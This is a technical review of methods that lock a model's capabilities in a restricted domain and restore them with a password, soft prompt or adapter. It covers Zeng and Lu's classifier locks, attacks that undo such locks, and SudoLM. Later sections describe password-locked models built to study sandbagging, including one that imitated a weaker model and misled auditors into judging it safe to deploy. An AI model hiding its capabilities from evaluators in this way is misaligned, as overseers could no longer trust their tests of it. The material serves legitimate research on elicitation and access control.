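# Small modules that restore restricted model capabilities for authorised users

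## The problem and the basic tools

AI developers sometimes want a model to perform well on a subject for some users and badly for everyone else. They can train the model to perform badly on that subject or refuse to answer, then give approved users a small module that restores its performance. The module may be a secret phrase placed before the user's question, a short sequence of trained numbers, or a set of extra weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output).

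Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, show the appeal of such a module with an application that has regular users and members. Regular users may query the model only on a limited range of data, while members may query it on anything. A model that does well only on the permitted data enforces the limit on regular users, but members then need a second model that does well on all the data, which doubles the computing and storage required. Zeng and Lu propose to train the restriction together with a key that lifts it, so that one model can serve both groups.

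The restricted domain is the subject or task on which ordinary users should get poor results or a refusal. An authorised user has the developer's approval to use the model in that domain. The locked model is the version ordinary users get, with the restriction in force, and the key is whatever small thing lifts the restriction.

### Why developers restrict a domain

The most discussed reason for restricting a capability is misuse. Knowledge of how to make a vaccine overlaps with knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, and skill at securing computers overlaps with skill at breaking into them. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe this as a dual-use dilemma for developers, because releasing such a capability to everyone invites harm but withholding it gives up the benefit. They propose borrowing access control from computer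 security, which has a long-standing principle that people should have only the permissions their task requires.

Large developers already sort their users in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the split to the worry that people could use the model's skills in those two areas to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. When Fable's classifiers, which screen for risky tasks, block a request, an older model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. OpenAI's *Trusted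 access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that is fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often and is limited to vetted defenders. A small key would put the restriction into the model, rather than depend on safeguards applied to a shared model as Anthropic does, and would avoid the second full copy that OpenAI's approach requires.

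Developers may also restrict a model to protect private or proprietary material. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, mentions sensitive and copyrighted content that a developer may want to keep out of a model's output. Roland and colleagues include the programming language Lisp among their restricted domains as a stand-in for a niche or proprietary codebase, which a company might want only its own engineers to be able to ask about. The motive can also be commercial. Zeng and Lu start by observing that a trained model is valuable intellectual property, and their members could equally be subscribers paying for an extra feature.

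These purposes call for locks of different strength. If a few determined people get a paid feature without paying, the developer only loses some revenue, but a lock on weapons knowledge has to stop even those people.

### Suppressed and absent capabilities

A locked model may fail in the restricted domain because the capability is suppressed or because it is absent. If the capability is suppressed, the model's weights still support it, although it does not appear in ordinary behaviour. If it is absent, the model never learned it or no longer has it, and would need training to gain it.

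What the key must contain depends on whether the model already has the restricted capability. A model might learn virology from research papers and then be trained to answer virology questions wrongly unless a password comes first. This password is only a switch and contains no virology. But if the model's training data never included those papers, no password can supply what they contained, so the key has to carry the capability itself, for instance as a block of weights trained on the papers.

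The two locked models can look the same from outside, because a latent capability and a missing one may start from identical scores, and further training can improve both. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The practical difference is how much information the improvement takes, which they measure with a quantity called excess description length. Suppose Alice has a set of questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and both hold the same starting model. Alice sends the answers one at a time, using the model's predictions as her code, so an answer the model expected takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both train their copies on it identically. The excess description length is the total number of bits Alice sent, minus the number needed to encode the answers to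 an equal number of new questions with the final model. It measures the predictive information that training has moved into the weights. Turning on a suppressed capability should take little of this information compared with teaching an absent one.

A key may use less information than it can store. An adapter with tens of thousands of weights may only switch on a capability the model already has, so a large key is poor evidence that the capability was absent. It is safer to infer that a capability was present when the key is very small. A ten-word password is too short to contain a course in virology, so if it restores good answers on the subject, the model already had the knowledge.

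Developers can lock a model in several ways, which differ in how much of the restricted capability remains. Refusal training and output filters restrict the model's output but, as Roland and colleagues note, leave the underlying capability intact. With data filtering, the developer removes the restricted domain from the training data and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Even then, the capability is only partly absent, because a model learns some virology from general biology. An outsider with enough data and computing power can also train the filtered model on what it missed.

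Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge or a capability from a model that already has it. Researchers disagree about what counts as unlearning. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field overuses the term, gives a strict definition under which an unlearned model should be approximately equivalent to one retrained without the data in question. The unlearned model must therefore also lose any useful skill it gained from those data. A method designed to keep the skill may be valuable, but under this definition it is suppression or editing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks forgetting on three levels, from behavioural suppression to removal that holds even against an attacker with full access to the weights. It places most gradient-based unlearning methods on the lowest level.

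Researchers also disagree about how to test whether a capability has been erased or only concealed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger restores it without changing the weights, and as erased if none does. Roland and colleagues instead fine-tune the restricted model on a small sample from the domain and measure how much of the capability returns. A capability that no prompt restores but that returns after brief training is therefore erased by the first test and suppressed by the second. The first test is poorly suited to many of the keys a developer might use. An adapter adds weights, so a capability that only an adapter restores would count as erased, whether the adapter taught the model the subject or only reactivated what it already knew.

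### Soft prompts, adapters and LoRA

Three tools recur in the design of keys. All of them were general methods for adapting a large model with little compute before anyone used them for access control.

A language model converts each piece of its input text, called a token, into a vector (a list of numbers). An ordinary prompt can use only the vectors in the model's vocabulary. A soft prompt is a short run of vectors that are learned in training, aren't limited to that vocabulary, and are placed before the vectors of the user's text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, keep every weight of the model fixed and train only the prompt. The developer stores p × e numbers for a prompt of p vectors of length e. For the largest model they consider, a prompt of five vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 20,480 numbers, while a tuned copy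 of the whole model has 11 billion. Because the model doesn't change, one running copy can handle requests with different prompts in the same batch. However, the prompt takes up input length that the user's text could have used.

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a model whose own weights usually stay fixed. The design in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) inserts small new layers into the network. When training starts, these layers pass their input through nearly unchanged, so the model behaves much as it did before. Some researchers use the word "adapter" more broadly. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, applies it to any method that trains a small, modular set of parameters, including LoRA.

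LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Much of a language model consists of large weight matrices, each of which multiplies a vector x to produce another vector. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the developer keeps it small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 LoRA for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. At rank 8, BA can change the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions. Raising r allows more directions but makes the module larger. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

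LoRA gives a developer two ways to serve the fine-tuned model. The developer can add BA into W₀, which produces a matrix of the original size, so the model runs no slower, and subtracting BA restores the original. But that copy is then unlocked for everyone who uses it, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that once the weights are merged, requests needing different modules are hard to combine in one batch. Alternatively, the developer can keep BA separate, which lets the server choose a module for each request but makes the model somewhat slower. This second option usually suits a service with members and regular users better.

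### Two meanings of full retraining

Claims that a key costs a small fraction of "full retraining" can refer to either of two quite different comparisons.

Full fine-tuning is further training that may change every weight of an existing model, and it produces a model as large as the original. Hu and colleagues calculate the storage this requires for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 gigabytes. A hundred fully fine-tuned versions need about 35 terabytes, while one shared model with a hundred LoRA modules of 35 megabytes each needs about 354 gigabytes. LoRA reduces training time much less than storage, because each training example still has to pass through the whole model. The stored file is roughly 10,000 times smaller, but training on GPT-3 was only about 25% faster.

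The other comparison is with training a separate model from scratch for each class of user, on data chosen for that class. Roland and colleagues call serving such models a gold standard for access control, but too expensive at the scale of the largest systems. Each set of capabilities a model should have, which they call a capability profile, needs its own training run. The number of profiles doubles with each restricted domain that a developer wants to switch on and off independently, so four domains require 2⁴ = 16 models. Their own method builds removable blocks of weights into a model during its initial training, and aims to approximate the separate models in that single run.

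A model trained separately on filtered data never learned the domain's material, but a fine-tuned model starts with whatever its parent learned, so fine-tuning it to fail in a domain may only suppress the capability. A key much smaller than a full set of fine-tuned weights may therefore depend on a capability that took a lot of compute to train and that the locked model still contains.

### The recovery fraction

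To compare keys across models and tests, it helps to express what a key restores as a share of what the lock took away:

recovery fraction = (score with key − locked score) / (reference score − locked score)

A value of 0 means the key did nothing, and 1 means it brought the model up to the reference. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a similar measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they trained large models on labels from smaller ones. Their "performance gap recovered" is 0 at the small model's score and 1 at the score of the large model trained on correct labels. They chose that upper score to represent everything the large model knows.

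The ceiling is less obvious with a key, and the choice of ceiling can change the result. Suppose a locked model scores 30% on a test of the restricted domain and 66% with its key. If the original model scored 70% before the developer locked it, the recovery fraction is 36/40, or 0.90. If the reference is a copy that the developer fully fine-tuned on the domain, and it scores 90%, the same key recovers 36/60, or 0.60. The first figure measures how well the key undoes the lock, while the second measures how close it comes to the best specialist the developer could have made. Part of that specialist's score may reflect things the original model never learned. If the capability was absent from the start, there is no unlocked original to compare with, so the natural reference is a model trained with the restricted data included.

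The lower end of the scale needs the same care. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing scores 25%, but a lock that trains the model to choose wrong answers can push it down to 5%. With a reference of 70%, a key that only makes the model guess at random would then score 20/65, or 0.31, without restoring any knowledge. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, avoids this by placing zero at the score of a model that never learned the material. This is a better baseline for deciding whether knowledge remains, but it requires training another model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures its gap from a pretrained model that nobody has locked, so its fractions are not comparable with those from a lock-and-key system, even when the numbers match.

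## Training the restriction and its key together

Training a restriction and its key together can shape the model's weights around the key, so a very small key may be enough to restore the capability. Zeng and Lu do this with text classifiers. They start from non-transferable learning, an earlier method that degrades a model in a chosen domain but offers no way to restore its performance there.

### Non-transferable learning

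Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, set out to limit a model's ability to handle data that differs somewhat from its training data. Researchers usually want this ability. A model trained on handwritten digits, for example, is more useful if it can also read house numbers in photographs. Earlier protection schemes controlled who could use a model, but authorised users could still apply it to any data. Wang and colleagues want to control the data as well. In their example, a company trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to prevent anyone from using it on teenagers.

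They treat an image classifier as two parts. A feature extractor converts each image into a vector, called its representation, and a classifier converts the representation into a label. Training uses labelled images from a permitted domain and a restricted domain, which this literature calls the source and the target, and minimises the loss

L = Lₛ − min(1, 0.1 · Lₜ · D)

Lₛ is the model's error on permitted images, Lₜ is its error on restricted images, and D grows with the distance between the two domains' representations. Minimising L therefore lowers the error on permitted images, raises it on restricted ones and moves the representations apart. Without the cap of 1, training could keep lowering L by making the restricted answers ever more wrong, even as the permitted answers got worse.

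D is meant to make the lock harder to undo. Raising Lₜ alone might change only the classifier and leave the restricted representations largely unchanged. Someone with a few labelled restricted images could then fine-tune the classifier and recover the lost accuracy.

In experiments on five collections of digit images, accuracy on the restricted domain fell to around 10%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The largest drop was on MNIST for models trained on MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on varied backgrounds. Normal training gave 97.0% accuracy on the plainer MNIST digits. When Wang and colleagues made MNIST the restricted domain, accuracy on it was 11.7%, while accuracy on MNIST-M fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

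In the same paper, Wang and colleagues train a model to work only on images that carry a faint pattern, called an authorised patch, which resembles a key. With MNIST as the permitted domain, the model scored 98.5% on MNIST images with the patch and 11.6% on MNIST images without it. It scored only between 7.7% and 17.7% on patched images from the other four collections, so the patch does not give anyone access to restricted data.

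Zeng and Lu object that a developer who trains such a lock cannot reopen the restricted domain. They also object that the training needs labelled restricted data, which can be hard to obtain. They address the data problem first.

### A lock without restricted labels

Their classifier uses the base version of BERT, a language model with 109 million weights that converts text into vectors. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input text x, and its final vector at that position, which has 768 numbers, serves as the representation ψ(x) of the whole text. A one-layer classifier f then predicts a label from ψ(x). Training changes the weights of both BERT and f.

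The loss has three terms. One is an ordinary classification loss on permitted text:

C = E[CE(f(ψ(x)), y)]

Here y is the correct label of x, and E is the average over the permitted training examples. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability.

Another term pushes the two domains' representations apart. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two collections of vectors are:

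d(S, T) = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)]

S is the permitted domain and T is the restricted one. The vectors s and s′ represent two permitted texts picked at random, and t and t′ represent two restricted texts picked the same way. The function k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²) measures similarity, from 1 for identical vectors to almost 0 for distant ones. If permitted and restricted texts have the same distribution of representations, random pairs are as similar on average across the domains as within them, and d is 0. If each domain forms its own cluster, the last average shrinks and d rises.

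Training should increase d, so it enters the loss with a minus sign and a cap:

M = −min(c, d(S, T))

Once d reaches c, further separation brings no benefit, and training can improve classification instead. Zeng and Lu set c to 10. With k as published, d cannot exceed 2 and the cap would never take effect, so their code presumably computes d on a larger scale.

Zeng and Lu suspected that the discrepancy term alone would leave a blurred boundary between similar domains, because it works on averages. They therefore add a domain classifier g, which predicts from a representation whether the text is permitted (0) or restricted (1):

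G(S, T) = E[CE(g(s), 0)] + E[CE(g(t), 1)]

Zeng and Lu took the domain classifier from work with the opposite goal. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) wanted a model to apply what it learned in one domain to another. They trained a domain classifier to tell the two domains apart, and trained the representations to defeat it by making the domains indistinguishable. Zeng and Lu train the representations to help the classifier, which makes the domains easier to distinguish.

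The full loss for the lock is

L = C + β·G(S, T) + λ·M

where β and λ set the weight of each separating term. In the experiments without a key, β is 0.5 and λ is 0.1.

Nothing in this loss rewards wrong answers on restricted text. Zeng and Lu justify the omission with a theorem on learning across domains:

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ · divergence(S, T) + constant

The divergence measures how well classifiers of a given type can distinguish the two domains. Ganin and colleagues use a version of the same result in the usual way, reducing the divergence to lower the upper limit on the restricted error. Zeng and Lu increase the divergence, which raises that limit. Their argument is weak because a higher limit does not force the error to rise, and they say only that the error "may" rise. The evidence that it does comes from their experiments, where the discrepancy grew about tenfold and restricted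 accuracy collapsed.

One simpler explanation is that the label classifier f learns only from permitted representations. If restricted text produces vectors far from these, f has not been trained on anything similar, so there is little reason to expect its output to depend on what the text means.

### A password or an adapter as the key

If a model fails on restricted text because the text's representations lie in the wrong region, a key can restore performance by moving them to the right one. Both of Zeng and Lu's keys do this without needing labels for the restricted text.

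The simpler key is a sentence that authorised users place before their input: "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." The bad grammar is deliberate. Unlike a soft prompt, this password consists of ordinary words that stay the same while training adjusts the model to respond to them.

There are now three collections of text: permitted text S, restricted text T, and restricted text with the password in front, P. The loss becomes

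L = C + β·G(S and P, T) + λ·[α·d(P, S) − min(c, d(S, T))]

The new term α·d(P, S) has a plus sign, so training pulls the representations of passworded text towards those of permitted text, while −min(c, d(S, T)) still pushes those of plain restricted text away from them. The domain classifier learns to put P and S in one class and T in the other. Zeng and Lu set the weight α to 5 in the experiments and multiply C by 4 to keep the distance terms from dominating.

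Their other key is an input adapter. BERT first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and the adapter changes these vectors before the rest of the model processes them:

a(x) = x + W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

In this formula, x is the vector of one token. The matrix W₁ projects it down to 64 numbers, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ projects the result back up to 768. The "x +" is a skip connection that adds the original vector to this result, so the adapter only has to learn a correction. The matrices hold 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 weights, and constant terms bring the total to about 99,000 parameters, or 0.09% of BERT's.

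*Input-Tuning* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design to help fixed language models with unfamiliar kinds of input. Its adapter processes each token separately because a module that combined information across the whole input might learn to do the task itself, with little contribution from the language model. Processing tokens separately also matters for a key. An adapter that handles one token at a time cannot compare two sentences, so if the task requires a comparison, the locked model has to make it.

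Zeng and Lu think of each token vector as having a part that carries meaning and a part that marks the domain. The adapter should change the domain part and preserve the meaning. A loss that only made restricted text resemble permitted text would not guarantee this, because the adapter could produce vectors that look permitted but have lost the information needed for classification. They therefore also run labelled permitted text through the adapter and add the resulting classification loss, written Cₐ:

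L = C + Cₐ + β·G(S and A, T) + λ·[α·d(A, S) − min(c, d(S, T))]

A is restricted text after the adapter has changed it, and it plays the same role as P in the password version. Here α is 10 and β is 1.5.

### How much the keys restore

The main experiments use MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, so random guessing would score 33.3%. Zeng and Lu divide the collection into five genres: articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations, government documents, travel writing and fiction. Each genre has about 69,000 to 74,000 training pairs and just under 2,000 test pairs. Taking one genre as permitted and another as restricted gives 20 combinations, and Zeng and Lu train on each three times with different random seeds.

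The table gives average accuracy in per cent across the genres or combinations. In the top row, the developer trains normally on the permitted genre and adds no lock.

| | Permitted, no key | Permitted, with key | Restricted, no key | Restricted, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 78.3 | – | 75.0 | – |
| Lock only | 77.4 | – | 35.3 | – |
| Lock and password | 77.5 | 73.3 | 36.0 | 69.7 |
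| Lock and adapter | 77.7 | 77.9 | 36.1 | 74.4 |

Training on one genre normally gives good results on the others. The lock removes almost all of that generalisation and lowers the score on the permitted genre by about one point. It also works about as well as Wang and colleagues' method, which uses restricted labels. When Zeng and Lu ran that method on the same data, restricted accuracy averaged 34.9%, compared with 35.3% for their own. However, Zeng and Lu still need some restricted labels to choose which saved version of each model to keep, because they use a score that includes restricted accuracy on a development set.

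Normal training on the permitted genre, which scores 75.0% on restricted text, shows what the model would have achieved without the lock. With this score as the reference for the recovery fraction, and with unrounded averages, the adapter recovers

(74.37 − 36.13) / (74.97 − 36.13) = 0.985

and the password recovers

(69.75 − 35.95) / (74.97 − 35.95) = 0.866

A developer could instead train a separate classifier on labelled examples from the restricted genre. Such a classifier averages 78.3% on its own genre. Measured against it, the adapter recovers 0.906 and the password 0.797. The extra shortfall reflects the classifier's training on around 70,000 labelled restricted examples, which neither key had.

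The password's results vary more around these averages than the adapter's. The adapter recovers about 0.95 or more relative to normal training in every combination. The password recovers between 0.74 (travel writing permitted, *Slate* restricted) and 0.96 (telephone conversations permitted, government documents restricted).

Zeng and Lu report that the adapter does better than the password by around 7% in relative terms, or 4.7 points of accuracy (74.4% against 69.7%). They suggest that the model has trouble telling restricted text from the same text with ten extra words in front, while the adapter can change every token's vector by any amount. An and colleagues' findings on ordinary adaptation fit this explanation. On a task that turns restaurant data into sentences, a soft prompt alone scored 64.5 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written answers. Adding an input adapter raised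 the score to 68.7, slightly above the 68.1 from full fine-tuning.

But the two keys were also trained differently. The adapter's loss includes Cₐ, which trains the model to classify labelled text that has passed through the key. The password's loss has no equivalent term, so the model never trains on labelled text with the password in front. Zeng and Lu did not test the adapter without Cₐ or the password with a matching term, so their experiments do not show how much of the gap comes from the form of the key.

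The missing term may also explain why the password lowers scores on permitted text. A member who leaves the password on for every query gets 73.3% in the permitted genre, while a regular user gets 77.5%. The adapter causes no such drop, and Cₐ trains the model on this combination of permitted text and key. A server could avoid the drop by adding the password only to restricted queries, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them.

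Zeng and Lu also tested both keys on Amazon reviews, with product categories as domains, and the password did nearly as well as the adapter. When the model had to decide whether a review was positive or negative, the lock reduced restricted accuracy to about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The password restored it to an average of 90.0% and the adapter to 90.5%. Normal training on the permitted category gives 89.4%, so both recovery fractions are slightly above 1. With three possible labels, normal training averaged 62.8% on the restricted category, the password 64.3% and the adapter 67.4%, which gives the adapter a recovery fraction of 1.16. The test sets are small, at 200 reviews per category for the two-label task and 600 for the other, but a fraction above 1 is not surprising. Pulling keyed restricted text towards permitted text is a standard technique for improving performance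 in a new domain, and normal training did not include it. A high recovery fraction here can therefore reflect some real improvement as well as the removal of the lock.

### What the separating terms contribute

Zeng and Lu also trained models without the domain classifier or without the discrepancy term. The figures are average accuracies on MultiNLI, in per cent.

| | Permitted | Restricted, no key | Restricted, with key |
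|---|---|---|---|
| Password, full loss | 77.5 | 36.0 | 69.7 |
| Password, no domain classifier | 76.9 | 39.5 | 69.5 |
| Password, no discrepancy term | 70.3 | 41.6 | 40.8 |
| Adapter, full loss | 77.7 | 36.1 | 74.4 |
| Adapter, no domain classifier | 70.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Adapter, no discrepancy term | 73.4 | 46.4 | 68.6 |

The password works mainly because of the discrepancy term. When that term is removed, restricted accuracy is about 41% with or without the password. Zeng and Lu's explanation is that the domain classifier can easily detect the password's words, so it can tell the domains apart without the large shift in representations that the password depends on.

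For the adapter, the domain classifier matters more. Without it, the lock itself fails, and ordinary users get 64.4% on restricted text. The reason lies in how training begins. The adapter's output is at first identical to its input, an arrangement that An and colleagues achieve by setting W₂ to zero. Adapted restricted text A is then the same as plain restricted text T, so d(A, S) equals d(S, T). With α at 10, and d below its cap, the discrepancy part of the loss is

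10·d(S, T) − d(S, T) = 9·d(S, T)

Training lowers this by bringing the two domains together, which is the opposite of locking. The domain classifier counteracts this effect because it has to put A in the permitted class and T in the restricted one. That is impossible while A and T are identical, so the adapter has to start changing its input.

The terms matter less for the lock without a key. Removing the domain classifier left restricted accuracy almost unchanged, at 35.5%, but reduced permitted accuracy from 77.4% to 74.0%. Removing the discrepancy term raised restricted accuracy to 43.1%.

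### Limits of the method

The developer must choose the key before training the lock. Both versions train the whole model with one particular key, and Zeng and Lu do not show that a new key could unlock an already locked model. If the password leaked, the developer would probably have to train the model again. The method also provides only two levels of access. As future work, Zeng and Lu propose freezing a locked model and training another module on top of it for each additional level.

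The locked model tends to give every restricted input the same label. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a majority-class baseline of 35.4% on the MultiNLI development set, which Zeng and Lu used for testing. The locked models' average accuracy is close to that, at about 36%. Zeng and Lu point out that accuracy could be a misleading measure of such a lock. If nearly all the restricted examples had the label that the model always gives, the locked model would appear to perform very well. A user who sent a few restricted queries could also notice that the answer never changed.

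The lock removes a narrower capability than those restricted in the previous section's examples. The model learns one task from labelled permitted text, and the lock prevents it from applying that skill to another genre. The lock does not hide a separate body of knowledge that the model has learned, such as virology. The model also only chooses among a few labels, so the results don't show whether a password could control a model that writes text.

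Other researchers have found ways to undo non-transferable learning without a key. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) tested five such locks on image classifiers. On one pair of photograph collections, a normally trained model scored 65.7% in the restricted domain, and Wang and colleagues' lock reduced this to 9.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the permitted training data did not remove the lock, but a specialised attack called TransNTL raised restricted accuracy to 44.3% with the same amount of data. The lock also makes a model worse on slightly distorted permitted images, and TransNTL exploits this side effect. The attacker trains the model to give the same answers on distorted images as on clean ones, which also restores much of its ability in the restricted domain. Against a later lock, H-NTL, the attack reached 63.7%, almost matching the normally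 trained model.

An attacker who has restricted data can attack the lock in other ways. Hong and colleagues used restricted images without labels to raise the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' locked model on such images to 52.8%. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) say in *SOPHON* that fine-tuning a model with this type of lock on only a few restricted samples easily makes it good at the restricted task.

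Zeng and Lu's lock is the only one for text among the eleven methods in Hong and colleagues' survey, and its original paper did not test it against fine-tuning on either domain. All these attacks involve retraining the model, so they require its weights. A developer can block them by running the model on its own servers and keeping the weights private. Once the developer releases the weights, an outsider may be able to restore the model's performance on the restricted domain without the password or the adapter.

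## Secret keys in a language model's prompt

Zeng and Lu's password controls a classifier, which can only choose a label. With a model that writes text, the developer can directly train one behaviour for prompts that contain the key and another for prompts that don't. Without the key, the model may attempt the task poorly or refuse it. The method resembles a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger phrase, except that the developer plants the trigger and the hidden behaviour is the useful one.

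### Imitating a weaker model

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Their purpose was to study how well testers can uncover hidden skills, not to control access. Developers test models for dangerous skills before release, and a test can miss a skill that a model has but does not display. To study this problem, they needed models with a skill they knew was hidden, and they could use the password to confirm that the skill was there.

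The training set contains two kinds of example:

x → weak answer

password + x + password → strong answer

x is a problem, and the model learns from both kinds of example by ordinary supervised training. For programming problems, the strong answers come from a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions. The weak answers come from Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion weights. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained Pythia to imitate the strong model, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the problem. The locked model starts from the same 7-billion-weight base as the strong model, so it can produce the strong answers.

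A locked model hides its lock much better by answering weakly than by refusing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless the prompt contained a password. A team of testers examined it and four other models, one of which was also locked. The testers had 160 person-hours but could not train the models, and they concluded that the model imitating the smaller Llama was the only one of the five fit to deploy.

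Such concealment suits an experiment on testing but is questionable in a product. An ordinary user who asks a medical question and gets a plausible wrong answer may act on it, whereas after a refusal, the user would at least know to look elsewhere.

### Reversing the preferred answer

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses refusals and is intended for access control. For example, a doctor may need information about prescription drugs that a cautious model withholds from everyone. The key is ten tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary, so it is meaningless and unlikely to appear in a normal conversation. It goes in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with the key in the user's message instead, it treated the tokens as text in several languages and tried to translate them.

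SudoLM uses direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a restricted question x with the key λ in front, the preferred answer is a helpful one, a, and the rejected answer is a refusal, r. The loss is

L(restricted) = −log σ(β · log[f(a | λ, x) / f₀(a | λ, x)] − β · log[f(r | λ, x) / f₀(r | λ, x)])

The term f(a | λ, x) is the probability the model being trained assigns to the helpful answer when the prompt contains the key and the question. f₀ is a fixed copy of the model from before this training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the helpful answer has become, and the second measures the same for the refusal. The number β controls how far the model may drift from the fixed copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when the helpful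 answer's probability has grown by a much larger factor than the refusal's.

Questions outside the restricted domain have the same loss without the key:

L(public) = −log σ(β · log[f(a | x) / f₀(a | x)] − β · log[f(r | x) / f₀(r | x)])

This term keeps the model helpful on everything else. The full objective is the sum of the two.

As published, the restricted term covers only questions that come with the key, so it would not teach the model to refuse. The model learns to refuse from the training data, which also include restricted questions without the key. For these questions, Liu and colleagues swap the pair, making the refusal the preferred answer and the helpful answer the rejected one.

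The swap forces the model to use the key. Let m be the difference inside σ, with the helpful answer first. A question with the key has loss −log σ(m), and the same question without it has loss −log σ(−m). If training changed the model's preferences equally in both cases, m would be the same in both, and the two losses would total at least 2 · log 2, or about 1.39, which is their total before training, when m is 0. The total can fall below that only if m is larger with the key than without it.

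### SudoLM's two experiments

The first experiment restricts a whole subject, medicine. Liu and colleagues took about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum where patients ask doctors questions, and kept a fifth of them for testing. For the public side of the test, they used GPT-4 to write 1,000 questions unrelated to medicine.

The second restricts particular facts. It uses TOFU, a dataset that other researchers built to test unlearning, with 20 questions and answers on each of 200 fictitious authors. Because the authors don't exist, no model can know about them in advance. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the whole dataset, then locked the 400 questions about 20 of the authors and left the other 3,600 public.

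For each model, the table compares the original, a copy fine-tuned on the material without a lock, and SudoLM with the key present. GPT-4 graded the medical answers against the doctors' replies. The TOFU score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces.

| | Medical, original | Medical, fine-tuned | Medical, SudoLM with key | TOFU, original | TOFU, fine-tuned | TOFU, SudoLM with key |
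|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.4 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 0.281 | 0.947 | 0.933 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.6 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 0.317 | 0.963 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 0.322 | 0.983 | 0.976 |

TOFU gives an unusually clean recovery fraction because the original model's score shows how a model performs without having learned the facts. If that score counts as 0 and the fine-tuned copy's score as 1, the key recovers between 0.98 and 0.99 of the difference in all three models. In the medical experiment, the original models already answered the questions fairly well, so most of what the lock withholds is knowledge they had before Liu and colleagues began the experiment.

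In the measure of control, a response counted as correct if the model answered a public question, answered a restricted question that came with the key, or refused a restricted question that came without it.

| | Medical, control accuracy | TOFU, control accuracy | TOFU, restricted questions answered without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.7% | 96.1% | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 98.1% | 1% |
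| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 94.8% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. The accuracy figures for TOFU overstate how well the lock works, because only 400 of the 4,400 test queries should be refused. A model that ignored the lock and answered everything would score 90.9%. Llama 3's 94.8% is consistent with it giving detailed answers to about 43 of the 400 restricted questions asked without the key, and refusing about 190 questions it should have answered. Some of the 43 answers may have been wrong, since this test only separates detailed answers from refusals. In the medical experiment, the same calculation gives less than 1% for every model.

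Medicine is probably easier to lock because medical questions are easy to recognise. In TOFU, restricted and public questions look alike, so the model has to learn which authors are restricted. Greenblatt and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave each domain its own password. The locks worked less well, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, such as easier and harder maths problems.

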